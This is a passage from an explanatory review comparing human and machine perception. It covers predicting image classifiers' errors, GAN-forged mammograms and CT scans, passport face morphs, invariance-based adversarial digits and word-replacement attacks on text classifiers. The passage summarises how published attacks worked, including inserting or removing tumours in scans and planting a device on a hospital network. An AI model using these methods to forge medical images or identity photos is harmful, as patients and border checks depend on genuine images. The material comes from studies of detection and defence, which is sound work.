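Yang and colleagues also asked seven other people whether they could tell the two categories in each trial apart, and averaged the answers into a familiarity score. When the categories were familiar, participants were better at predicting the machine's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors. The paper's example is two dog breeds, the Yorkshire terrier and the silky terrier. Somebody who knows dogs can easily tell them apart and expects the classifier to do the same, whereas somebody who doesn't is more willing to think it might make a mistake, which fits projection. However, a person who can't tell the breeds apart and picks one at random will match half of the machine's errors without predicting any of them, so part of the apparent advantage of being unfamiliar with the categories is luck.

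### How both results could be true

Nartker and colleagues found that people can anticipate a machine's failures, while Folke and colleagues found that people mostly expect the machine to be right. People may be fairly good at ranking photographs by difficulty but predict errors far too rarely.

Folke and colleagues' own figures allow for this. Their participants chose the wrong label for 26% of the adversarial images on which the classifier had erred, but for only 3% of the pictures it had got right. Under the signal detection model, that gives

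d′ = z(0.257) − z(0.027) = −0.65 − (−1.93) ≈ 1.3

If asked which of two photographs the machine would get wrong, a viewer with this d′ would be right about 82% of the time. The calculation is rough, because the two options were chosen differently for the machine's errors and its correct answers, and some of the apparent insight may be people's own mistakes. But it shows that a person could be good at picking the photograph the machine will get wrong and still be bad at predicting what answer it will give.

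The distinction matters for a reviewer who sees one picture at a time and has to decide whether it is worth a second look, with no easier photograph for comparison. The fifth experiment by Nartker and colleagues is the best evidence that people can make this judgment from a single picture.

### Do explanations help people foresee errors?

The saliency maps in both experiments show how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's answer. Yang and colleagues derived theirs from a theory of teaching, in which a pixel gets more weight if showing it makes a simulated learner more likely to reach the classifier's answer. Their method is mathematically equivalent to an existing one that repeatedly hides random parts of the picture and records which visible pixels go with a high score for the label.

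In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The map puts more weight on the weathervane on top of the barn than on the building itself. A person who knows what a barn looks like can see that the weathervane is a strange place to look for one, and may conclude that the classifier has made a mistake.

The other kind of explanation was a set of four photographs from the training data, two from each candidate category. A program picked them so that a simulated learner who had seen them would be likely to give the classifier's answer. These examples helped less with errors than saliency maps did. Folke and colleagues describe the gain from saliency maps on adversarial images as about four times the gain from examples, but the ratio of their coefficients (1.01 and 0.46) is a little over two. Showing maps and examples together was no better than showing maps alone.

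Even with maps, people predicted only 49% of the classifier's answers to adversarial images, about what a coin toss would achieve. They weren't guessing at random, because they still predicted 95% of its correct answers. It is unclear how much of the gain from the maps came from insight into the classifier and how much from a general readiness to expect mistakes.

In the earlier experiment, nearly all of the change came from people being readier to predict errors. The 66 people who got maps, carefully chosen examples and named categories predicted 44% of the classifier's errors, up from 33% without maps or examples, but only 79% of its correct answers, down from 85%. Their d′, which measures how well they told errors from correct answers, rose only from about 0.60 to 0.65. Folke and colleagues' figures show a larger rise in d′ with maps, from about 1.3 to 1.6.

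Yang and colleagues' explanations raised the overall score from 50% to 55%, but their experiment contained two errors for every correct answer, and so it rewarded suspicion. If the classifier had erred on one picture in 20, the same percentages would have produced the opposite result:

without explanations: 0.95 × 85.3% + 0.05 × 32.5% ≈ 83%

with explanations: 0.95 × 78.9% + 0.05 × 44.0% ≈ 77%

The extra suspicion was partly selective. Saliency maps weakened the link between familiarity and prediction, making people more willing to expect errors on pictures they found easy, where projection is most misleading. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that the maps help people separate their own view of a picture from the machine's. In the later experiment, the maps also raised accuracy more for adversarial images than for ordinary errors, presumably because the classifier relies on stranger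 parts of an adversarial image.

Well-chosen examples helped people predict the classifier's correct answers, especially for unfamiliar categories, but had no reliable effect on how well they predicted its errors. Someone who has never seen a silky terrier can learn from the examples what one looks like, and then predict the classifier's answer when it is correct.

Both kinds of explanation have limited practical use for predicting a classifier's answer, because the program computes them from that answer. A system that can show a reviewer the map can also show the label, which makes prediction unnecessary. Asking people to predict the answer measures whether they understand the classifier, not how they would use a label they can already see. A more useful test of anticipation would be whether people can learn how a classifier tends to label pictures and apply that to new ones without further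 help. Yang and colleagues gave participants no feedback after each picture, so their experiment offers little evidence on that.

### Do the older results apply to current models?

Both of these experiments used ResNet-50, a network from 2015. Image classifiers have since overtaken people in some conditions where people used to do much better. *LAION-C* (2025) compared people and classifiers on photographs with artificial distortions, such as shuffled tiles or stickers that cover part of the object. The best models matched or slightly beat people on several distortions. With stickers, geometric shapes and an uneven pattern of brightness, the best model did far better than the best human participant.

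Projection can therefore also lead people to underestimate the machine. A reviewer who can't make out the object behind the stickers may expect the machine to fail as well, even though it is more reliable than the reviewer. With ResNet-50, the main danger was too much confidence in the machine, but with a current model, people who rely on their own sense of difficulty could also send for review many pictures that the machine classifies correctly.

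Better accuracy has not made the remaining errors human. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* found consistent differences between the mistakes of people and those of models, even when the model was more accurate overall. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models on distorted images using a measure called error consistency, which in its standard form is

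κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected from their accuracy alone. The correction is needed because accurate viewers agree often, whatever the cause of their errors. Two viewers who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will still both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the images. That would give κ = 0, while agreement on 91% would give κ = 0.5.

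For almost all the models tested, two people's responses to distorted images were more consistent with each other than a person's were with the model's. One participant's mistake was therefore better evidence of how another participant would respond than of how one of these models would. This suggests that a reviewer who asks "Would I find this hard?" will predict a colleague's mistakes better than a model's.

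Models that describe pictures in words also hallucinate, meaning that they plausibly describe something that isn't there (*Illusions in Humans and AI*, 2025). A reviewer might guess from the look of a straw umbrella that a classifier will call it a broom, but can hardly guess from a photograph which absent object a model will mention.

No one in these comparisons was asked to predict a model's errors. Experiments with language models come closer to testing this, though they concern answers and choices rather than photographs.

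#### Predictions about language models

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make for a human user in a series of decision problems. The average prediction was substantially closer to the average human choice than to the model's. People thus overestimated how similar the model's choices were to human ones, much as Yang and colleagues' participants did with labels. However, a choice about money has no true label, so the experiment doesn't show how often assuming this similarity leads people to miss an error.

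*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how this affects which questions people give to a model. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked whether they wanted to revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. People did not change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to produce a change.

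A hypothetical case from the paper shows how a better model can give worse results. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who watches B solve a multivariable problem will naturally assume that it can do single-variable calculus too. If the user has equal numbers of all three kinds of question, they will give A only the arithmetic, which it will get right, but they will give B everything, and it will get a third of the answers wrong.

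Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict how people revise their estimates, then used it to work out which questions people would give to various models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models did better. When the consequences were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a short interaction left people overconfident about them. These decisions were simulated, and GPT-4 is several generations old. But the cause is a mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for the model, and a model can become much more accurate while the mismatch remains.

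*SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether language models can predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, found a more hopeful result. The models were more accurate on questions that people rated as easier, and on those whose outcomes people rated as more feasible to predict. The models' own confidence ratings did not track their accuracy in this way, and they often gave high confidence to wrong predictions. This agrees with Nartker and colleagues' suggestion that people have a useful sense of how hard a case is, even if they are poor at predicting the machine's answer.

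Such ratings could help select cases for review when a model's confidence scores don't help identify its likely errors. However, someone would have to rate every case, and the ratings capture only difficulty that people can perceive.

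## What happens when the alteration changes the content itself?

Researchers use "semantic attack" for two kinds of alteration, only one of which changes what the picture shows. Some use it for changes of colour or style that keep the true label, as in SemAdv, one of the recolouring attacks that people found easy to spot. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use "semantic" for changes to the content, such as a few extra pixels that turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. Content forgeries, such as a tumour painted into a scan, are also semantic in this sense.

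| Alteration | Original picture | What a careful viewer now sees | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring attack | dog | dog in odd colours | "cat" |
| Content forgery | healthy lung | lung with a tumour | "tumour" |
| Change of content that leaves the classifier's label in place | 3 | 5 | "3" |

A person who labels the recoloured dog or the redrawn digit will disagree with the classifier, so independent review exposes the problem. Review will not catch the error in the forged lung, because the person will agree with the classifier.

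### Forged mammograms

Qianwei Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, forged mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and tested them on a diagnostic model and specialists. This Zhou is not the Zhou of Zhou and Firestone. The team used 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained the model on about 80% of the data and kept 10% for testing.

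The forged mammograms came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. One generator learned to insert cancerous-looking tissue into healthy mammograms, and another learned to remove it from mammograms of women with cancer. Training penalized changes to the original image, which kept the rest of the breast much the same.

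The test set contained 74 images with cancer and 364 without. The model classified 363 of these correctly, and the forgeries reversed its answer in 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%), while inserting it worked in 209 of 319 (65.5%).

#### What the specialists noticed

Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake, with "unsure" as a third option. They first looked at 100 images that they knew were real, then at another 100 without being told that these were also real. Next, they judged 436 images, half of them forged. For training, they studied 100 real images, each beside its forged version and a picture of the difference between the two. Finally, they judged 440 new images, again half forged.

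| Reader | Years in breast imaging | Fakes identified, before training | Fakes identified, after | Real images accepted, before | Real images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Experience didn't predict success. Reader 1, who had practised longest, caught the fewest forgeries before training, and Reader 4 did much better than the rest with half as many years of practice. Taking longer didn't help either. Readers 2 and 5 were the slowest and the least accurate overall.

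Training helped Readers 2 and 3 identify fakes and made no real difference to Readers 1 and 4. It made Reader 5, the least experienced, perform worse, and afterwards that reader doubted real images more often than forged ones. Readers 1 and 2 also became less accurate on real images.

Reader 2's improvement on fakes looks like a change of threshold, not of skill. By the signal detection measure used for altered photographs, Reader 2's ability to tell fakes from real images was

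before training: d′ = z(0.51) − z(0.35) ≈ 0.41

after training: d′ = z(0.65) − z(0.51) ≈ 0.36

Reader 2 had only become more likely to call any image fake. Only Reader 3 clearly improved, judging 75% of all images correctly after training, up from 67%. The five readers' overall accuracy averaged about 64% both before and after training, so Zhou and colleagues seem generous in calling the training promising. They suggest that clearer instruction might work better, since nobody explained the paired images to the readers.

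They also argue that clinics could tolerate some false alarms, because checking a suspicious image takes little effort compared with the harm of missing an attack. But when the readers saw 100 real images without being told what they were, they did not accept 8% to 47% of them as real. A clinic where nearly every image is genuine would face similar false-alarm rates in its daily work.

The test was also harder than normal work in some respects. The readers had no patient notes or earlier mammograms, and the images had less than half the resolution of the largest originals, both horizontally and vertically.

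### Did the forgeries fool the model?

One could object that the model made no mistake. Its task is to detect whether a mammogram shows cancer, so if the forger has altered the image to show cancer, "cancer" is the correct label.

The main evidence for this view is a measure called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The model gives each image a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it:

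AUC = P(score of a cancer image > score of a healthy image)

On the real images the AUC was 0.82, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 74 cancer images and 364 healthy ones form 26,936 pairs, so the cancer image had the higher score in roughly 22,000 of them.

For the forged images, Zhou and colleagues reversed the labels, counting an inserted cancer as cancer and a removed one as healthy. The AUC against these labels was 0.94, higher than the 0.82 the model achieved against biopsy results on real images. If the forgeries had not affected the model's scores, the AUC would have been about 0.18 (1 − 0.82), because the images would have kept the same ranking while their labels were reversed.

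The error rates also fit the objection. The model labelled 65.5% of the images with inserted cancers "cancer", compared with 59.5% of those with real cancers. It labelled 95.5% of the images with cancers removed "healthy", compared with 87.6% of the truly healthy images. The rates for forged images cover only those whose originals the model had classified correctly, but the model seems to have treated forgeries much like real images of the same kind.

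However, an AUC of 0.94 can't establish whether the forgeries changed what a radiologist would see in the mammograms. If an attacker had used invisible noise to push every image towards the opposite label, the AUC against the attacker's labels could be close to 1 even though every image would look unchanged to a radiologist. The five readers' judgments don't answer the question either, because the readers judged only whether the images were real and weren't asked for a diagnosis.

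The forger's training gives some reason to suspect that invisible patterns played a part. To save time, the researchers started the discriminator from a copy of the trained diagnostic model, so the generator trained against a close variant of the model it would later attack. It may have picked up patterns that this model responds to and radiologists don't, which could explain why the model separated forged images better than real ones. That advantage disappeared at a lower resolution, where the AUC was 0.79 for forgeries and 0.82 for real images, although the forgeries still reversed 69% of the model's correct answers.

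The 69.1% is therefore a poor measure of brittleness. A model is brittle if its answer changes when nothing relevant in the picture has changed. If a radiologist would also diagnose cancer from a forged image, the model's answer fits the picture even though the patient doesn't have cancer, and making the model more robust would not help. If the radiologist would see no cancer where the model diagnosed it, the model is brittle. The study doesn't show how many of the 251 forgeries belong to each case.

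The 112 forgeries that failed to change the model's answer also don't show that it was robust. All but two were inserted cancers. Some may have been unconvincing, but the model also missed about 40% of real cancers, so it would probably miss many convincing fake ones.

### Detail that radiologists do not use

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could respond to parts of a mammogram that a radiologist disregards. They removed fine detail from the images and checked whether the radiologists' or the model's diagnoses changed.

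They used a Gaussian low-pass filter, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns and weakens the fine ones. A pattern with D cycles per millimetre keeps this share of its strength:

M = exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

where D₀ sets the severity. A pattern at D₀ keeps about 61% of its strength, one twice as fine keeps 14%, and one three times as fine keeps 1%. The result is a smoothly blurred mammogram.

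Ten radiologists each read the same 720 examinations, looking for cancer in each breast. For every examination, the researchers randomly chose one of nine filtering levels, from none to severe. No radiologist saw the same examination twice, because remembering it could have influenced the second diagnosis. Five neural networks, trained on unfiltered images, diagnosed every examination at every level.

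This left gaps in the human data, which the researchers filled with a statistical model. It gives the probability that a reader calls a case malignant as

p = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The term b allows for the type of lesion, μ for the individual case and ν for the reader's habits with that type of lesion. The effect of filtering is γ, estimated separately for each severity and type of lesion.

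The effect of blurring depended on the type of lesion. Blurring microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks, made both radiologists and networks less confident and less accurate. Blurring soft tissue lesions, which are larger and include masses, made the networks less confident and worse at separating malignant cases from the rest, but had almost no effect on the radiologists. This difference between radiologists and networks disappeared when the researchers analysed both types of lesion together.

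Seven radiologists also marked up to three suspicious regions in each image from 120 of the examinations. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those regions hurt the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Blurring only the inside of the regions hurt it less. The networks were evidently using fine detail scattered across the breast, mostly in places where the radiologists had seen nothing suspicious.

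A radiologist has no reason to react to a change in such detail, because it doesn't bear on the diagnosis. The networks didn't strictly need the detail either, since those trained on blurred images separated malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases about equally well at all severities. But ordinary training made networks depend on it because it predicted cancer in the training images, just as non-robust patterns in everyday photographs predict their labels.

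Makino and colleagues only removed detail, so their experiment shows a weakness an attacker could exploit, not a successful attack. The human result is based on only about 30 malignant soft tissue cases, too few to rule out a small effect on radiologists. Still, the experiment makes it more plausible that the diagnostic model responded to both visible and faint changes in the forged mammograms. A generator that redraws the whole image could add a visible lesion in one place and change faint texture everywhere else.

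### Forged CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered CT scans, which combine many X-ray slices into a three-dimensional image. They added signs of lung cancer to some scans and removed them from others, then asked three radiologists for diagnoses.

Their program cuts a small block out of the scan and blanks the centre. A GAN trained on either large nodules (10 to 16 mm across) or tiny benign ones (under 3 mm) fills the gap. The filled block would look too smooth, so the program adds noise to match the rest of the scan, then pastes the block back without changing anything outside it.

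The radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. In the first trial they diagnosed 80 scans, spending about ten minutes on each, without knowing that 60 were forgeries. The screening model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer processed the same scans. Counted by patient, the results were:

| Scans | Outcome | Three radiologists together | Screening model |
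|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer inserted | diagnosed cancer | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | missed the cancer | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 |
| 10 with real cancer, unaltered | diagnosed cancer | 29 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| 10 healthy, unaltered | found no cancer | 30 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |

By count, the removals fooled the radiologists 90% of the time, though the paper's text gives 94% in one place and an average of 95.8% in another. By any of these figures, the forgeries nearly always worked. The radiologists recommended immediate surgery or a biopsy for about a third of the inserted cancers and some kind of follow-up for all of them. One radiologist noticed noise where a tumour had been, and none reported anything else unusual.

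The objection that the model had read the picture correctly is much stronger here, because three specialists drew the same conclusions as the model from the forged tissue. The screening model also played no part in training the forging system. Independent review would have found almost no disagreement to investigate.

In the second trial, Mirsky and colleagues told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find forgeries among 20 scans. Inserted cancers now fooled them 60% or 70% of the time, and removals 87% or 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The radiologists correctly identified only 2 of the 30 removals they judged, and wrongly reported a removal at 5 of 23 untouched sites. The warning led them to doubt some of the tumours they could see, but it gave them little help in detecting removals, which left no tumour to examine.

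These are small numbers from three people. The model was also fooled less often than the paper's summary suggests, since it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose cancer the forger had tried to remove from the scans.

#### X-rays with no patient

A more recent study used X-rays that an image generator made from scratch, so there was no original scan to alter. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists in six countries. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, they first rated and diagnosed 154 X-rays, half real and half made with GPT-4o, without knowing the study's purpose. Seven (41%) spontaneously realised that some were artificial. Once the radiologists knew, they told real from artificial with 75%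 accuracy, and with 70% accuracy for chest X-rays from a specialised generator. Years of experience again made no difference.

JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and artificial images. The radiologists could recognise what an artificial X-ray was meant to show even when they failed to notice that it was artificial. Reviewers need this ability to read real, unaltered scans, but it leads them to the attacker's diagnosis when the scan is fake.

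The four AI models that did the same task on the GPT-4o images scored between 56% and 85%, and GPT-4o itself scored highest. The models and images all date from 2025 or earlier, so images from newer generators may well be harder to detect. The press release recommends invisible watermarks and cryptographic signatures attached when a technologist takes the image. A signature lets a hospital check whether anyone has altered the file since, without relying on how the image looks. Signatures would have stopped the kind of attack that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated, with permission, in a hospital whose network carried scans unencrypted. They hid a small computer on the network between a scanner and the archive.

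### Passport photographs that resemble two people

Forgery can also change who a picture appears to show. A face morph blends photographs of two people into one that resembles both. *Face morphing attacks* describes how this can defeat passport checks. Someone with no criminal record applies for a passport using a morph of their own face and the face of a person whose record prevents them from travelling. An official compares the photograph with the applicant and sees a reasonable match. The other person can then travel on the passport, and watermarks don't help because the document is genuine.

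People are bad at matching unfamiliar faces to begin with. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and did no better than students in a separate test. Some officers were very accurate, but this was unrelated to their training or length of service.

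A morph is even harder to spot, because it contains some of the traveller's face. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment by Robertson and colleagues in which 28 people who knew nothing about morphs accepted 68% of half-and-half blends as a match. More recently, Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reported a similar acceptance rate of just over two thirds, which improved by only 10 percent when people learned what morphs were.

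Godage and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 469 professionals and 103 people who did not examine documents. The professionals came from more than 40 countries and included border guards, case handlers and document examiners. The researchers made morphs from photographs of 48 people, pairing those who looked alike. Experts then retouched the morphs to remove flaws such as a double outline around the iris, and printed and scanned some of them, which hides more traces. Observers saw each suspect photograph beside a trusted one from an automated border gate. In a second test, 410 of the professionals saw a suspect photograph alone.

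*Man vs Machine*, from the University of Reading, gives accuracy by profession for what appears to be the same study, since both have 572 participants in total.

| Viewers | What they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Border guards | suspect photograph and a trusted one | 64.7% |
| Face comparison experts | suspect photograph and a trusted one | 72.6% |
| 100 online workers | no trusted photograph | 58.3% |
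| Online workers after some training | no trusted photograph | 59.2% |
| 42 people new to morphs | no trusted photograph | 79.2% |
| 14 people very familiar with morphs | no trusted photograph | 97.1% |

The last four rows come from earlier experiments in the review by Godage and colleagues: two by Nightingale and colleagues and two by Zhang and colleagues. The morphs differed between experiments, so a difference between two rows may reflect the morphs as much as the viewers' skill. Zhang and colleagues included morphs made with GANs, which their viewers found easier to detect.

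Even so, the 97.1% is an important exception. Those 14 people knew morphing very well, whereas most document examiners specialize in documents, so specific practice may help where general expertise doesn't. *Detecting morphed passport photos* offers some support for this. Lay people told only to look for images that "don't look quite right" detected morphs at chance level, but their error rate was about 10% during training with feedback. But during training they always saw two photographs and knew that one was genuine, which is much easier than checking an application.

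Software does somewhat better than most officials. The four detection programs that Godage and colleagues tested were all more accurate than their human observers. CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* reports accuracy of 72% to 90% for programs that compare a suspect photograph with a trusted one. Without a trusted photograph, accuracy drops sharply when the program has not encountered the morphing method before. The August 2025 guidance from the US standards institute (NIST, 2025) describes using detection programs alongside trained staff, and what an agency might do once either has flagged a photograph.

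### When people see the change and the model does not respond

Tramèr and colleagues studied the reverse of the usual attack. Let O(x) be the label that people give to picture x, and f(x) the model's label. Both start out as the correct label y. The attacker then makes a new picture x′, changing no pixel by more than ε. In the usual attack

f(x′) ≠ y, while O(x′) = y

In the reverse case

f(x′) = y, while O(x′) is a different class

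The researchers call this an invariance-based adversarial example, because the model's answer stays the same when it ought to change.

Their main finding is that defences against the usual attack can create this weakness. Let ε* be the smallest change that would make people see a particular 3 as another digit. Suppose a developer trains the model to keep its label under every change up to ε, and ε is larger than ε*. Then people will see at least one picture within the limit as another digit, while the model still labels it a 3. Choosing a smaller ε avoids this for that 3, but may leave the model open to larger changes that people would ignore. No single pixel limit prevents both problems, because pixel distance only roughly matches how different two pictures look to people.

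To test this, researchers altered handwritten digits and showed them to 40 people. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit. An automated method that changed about 26 pixels succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. When it could instead change any pixel, but by no more than 40% of the range from black to white (ε = 0.4), it succeeded on 37%. One of the researchers then altered digits by hand under the same limit and succeeded on 88%.

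The team compared the models' labels with the new labels that people gave. On successful automated alterations at ε = 0.4, the labels matched 51% of the time for an undefended network but only 8% of the time for a network designed to resist attacks.

The designers of one tested model had proved that, for at least 87% of the ordinary test digits, no change up to ε = 0.4 could move the model away from the correct original label. On the 100 automated alterations, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The proof was sound, but it guarantees accuracy only when the alteration leaves the digit itself the same.

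This 2020 work used very simple images because no other vision task then had models robust enough to show the effect clearly. Tramèr and colleagues expected the effect to appear in photographs once defences improved. The small photographs that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier suggest how it could, since people could no longer see the original object in some of them, even though ε was much smaller. Training a model to keep calling such a picture "horse" when people see a dog would build in this weakness.

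Independent review works well in this case because the disagreement is easy to see: the reviewer reads a 5 and the model returns a 3. A system that uses the model's guarantee to decide which pictures can skip human review could miss it.

The person is not always right about what matters, though. If someone alters a 3 on a cheque to look like a 5, a person would read 5, but a model that still returns 3 gives the amount the writer intended. A diagnostic model that misses a tumour inserted into an image is also correct about the patient, but only because of a flaw that would make it miss real tumours too.

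## Do people do better with text, sound and web pages?

A change to a photograph can be too small for anyone to see, but a careful reader can see even the smallest change to a text, which swaps, adds or deletes one character. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* that the usual definition of an adversarial input, which requires a barely perceptible change, therefore fits text badly. Attackers instead look for visible changes that readers won't mind because the text still sounds natural and means the same thing.

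### Replacing words

The most common attacks on text replace whole words. One of them, TextFooler, ranks the words by how much they affect the classifier's label. It then replaces the important ones, one at a time, with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech until the label changes.

Mozes and colleagues used TextFooler against a classifier that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". One review complained that big-name stars had appeared in one of the "dullest" movies the writer had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier's label went from negative to positive, although the rest of the review still complained about the film. Human readers rated the sentiment of the altered review at 1.0 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), so the change did not mislead them. They also found it almost as natural as the original (4.0 against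 4.5 out of 5).

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested both noticing and recognition on a larger scale. They recruited 378 adults and used nine word-replacement attacks to alter reviews from three collections. Each participant read five altered and five original texts of up to 50 words, one at a time, and labelled each as positive or negative, rated its clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, participants saw altered texts beside the originals and rated how well the altered versions kept the meaning.

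| Attack | Flagged as altered | Given the original label | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 51% | 55% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| BERTAttack | 64% | 71% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 56% | 55% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 47% | 84% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 59% | 88% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 64% | 87% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PSO | 69% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 66% | 75% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
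| TextFooler | 62% | 86% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| All nine | 60% | 72% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 21% | 89% | 3.44 | – |

Readers flagged 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals, which gives a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 1.05. That falls between the estimates for photographs altered at ε = 8 (0.88) and ε = 16 (1.85). Readers therefore noticed the alterations only about as well as viewers notice faint noise in a picture, even though every changed word was visible. In the texts they flagged, they picked out only 45% of the altered words. People with professional proficiency in English caught more of the altered texts than native speakers or people with limited English did.

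Readers seem to have relied mainly on whether a text made sense. They flagged 87% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" but only 26% of those they rated "very clear", not much more than the 21% of original texts they flagged. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical where people are involved. That conclusion may hold only for an attack's average output, because an attacker can generate many versions and discard the unclear ones.

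Bad grammar may also make readers suspicious, although the paper reports that readers flagged only 45% of altered texts in which they saw grammar errors and 73% of those in which they saw none. The researchers may have read the answers the wrong way round, in which case the 73% applies to the texts with errors. Their questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so a "yes" would mean that the reader saw no errors. Reversing the answers would also remove another oddity. BERTAttack's texts apparently had the fewest errors when readers saw them alone, but the most added errors when readers compared them with the originals.

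### When the classifier's new label is right

Replacing a word can change what a text says, and then the classifier may be right to change its label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave altered texts the original label 72% of the time. There were only two labels, so in the other 28% of cases readers chose the classifier's new label, and an independent review would have found no disagreement. Readers also disagreed with the official label of 11% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for roughly 17 of those 28 percentage points.

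How often readers give an altered text its original label varies a lot between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, they did so only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. CLARE's texts had the second-highest clarity rating of the nine attacks but shared the lowest rating for preserving the original meaning. Readers apparently understood many of them well enough, but the attack had changed their meaning.

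BAE and CLARE both use a language model to suggest replacement words that fit the surrounding text, which may explain this. The model could suggest replacing "boring" with "gripping" in "a boring film" because both words fit, but a classifier that then labels the sentence positive is correct.

These cases resemble content forgeries, except that they often defeat the attacker's purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that someone who writes a hateful post or a fake news story wants people to understand it. If the attack makes a hateful post harmless, letting it through the filter is not an error.

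#### People as attackers

Mozes and colleagues tested whether people could choose better replacement words than programs do. They had 43 online workers change film reviews one word at a time while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers saw how each change affected the classifier, and coloured highlighting showed which words influenced it most. Other people then rated the results without knowing the original label. The researchers also ran four programs on the same 170 reviews.

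| Attacker | Reviews whose label changed | Of those, original sentiment kept | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 515 |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The last column counts how often the attacker consulted the classifier for each successful change that kept the sentiment. People consulted it far less than any program did, but 42% of their successes changed the sentiment for readers too. When people failed to fool the classifier, they kept the sentiment 90% of the time. Perhaps the easiest way to make a good classifier call a review positive is to make the review more positive, and workers who saw its score after every change drifted towards doing that. If only changes that fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment for readers count as successes, multiplying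 the table's two percentages gives a success rate of 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler.

BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of its successful attacks here, but in only 55% of the judgements collected by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Text length probably explains part of the gap. BAE changed about 4% of the words in these film reviews, which left plenty of complaints or praise intact. In a text of at most 50 words, the sentiment may depend on a single adjective. Mozes and colleagues also averaged several ratings per review and excluded reviews with an average exactly in the middle of the scale, which removes some of the disagreement.

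The classifier's new label matches what readers think in between 7% and 45% of supposedly successful attacks, depending on the attack and the text. Neither study asked people to predict the classifier's error. With only two labels, anyone who knew that the classifier had failed would also know its answer, so such a test would only measure whether people could tell that it had failed.

### Misspellings

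Other attacks misspell words by changing single characters. People read "terribel" as "terrible", but a classifier may treat it as an unknown word. Dyrmishi and colleagues left these attacks out of their experiment because people easily detect them, and spelling and grammar checkers can reverse them.

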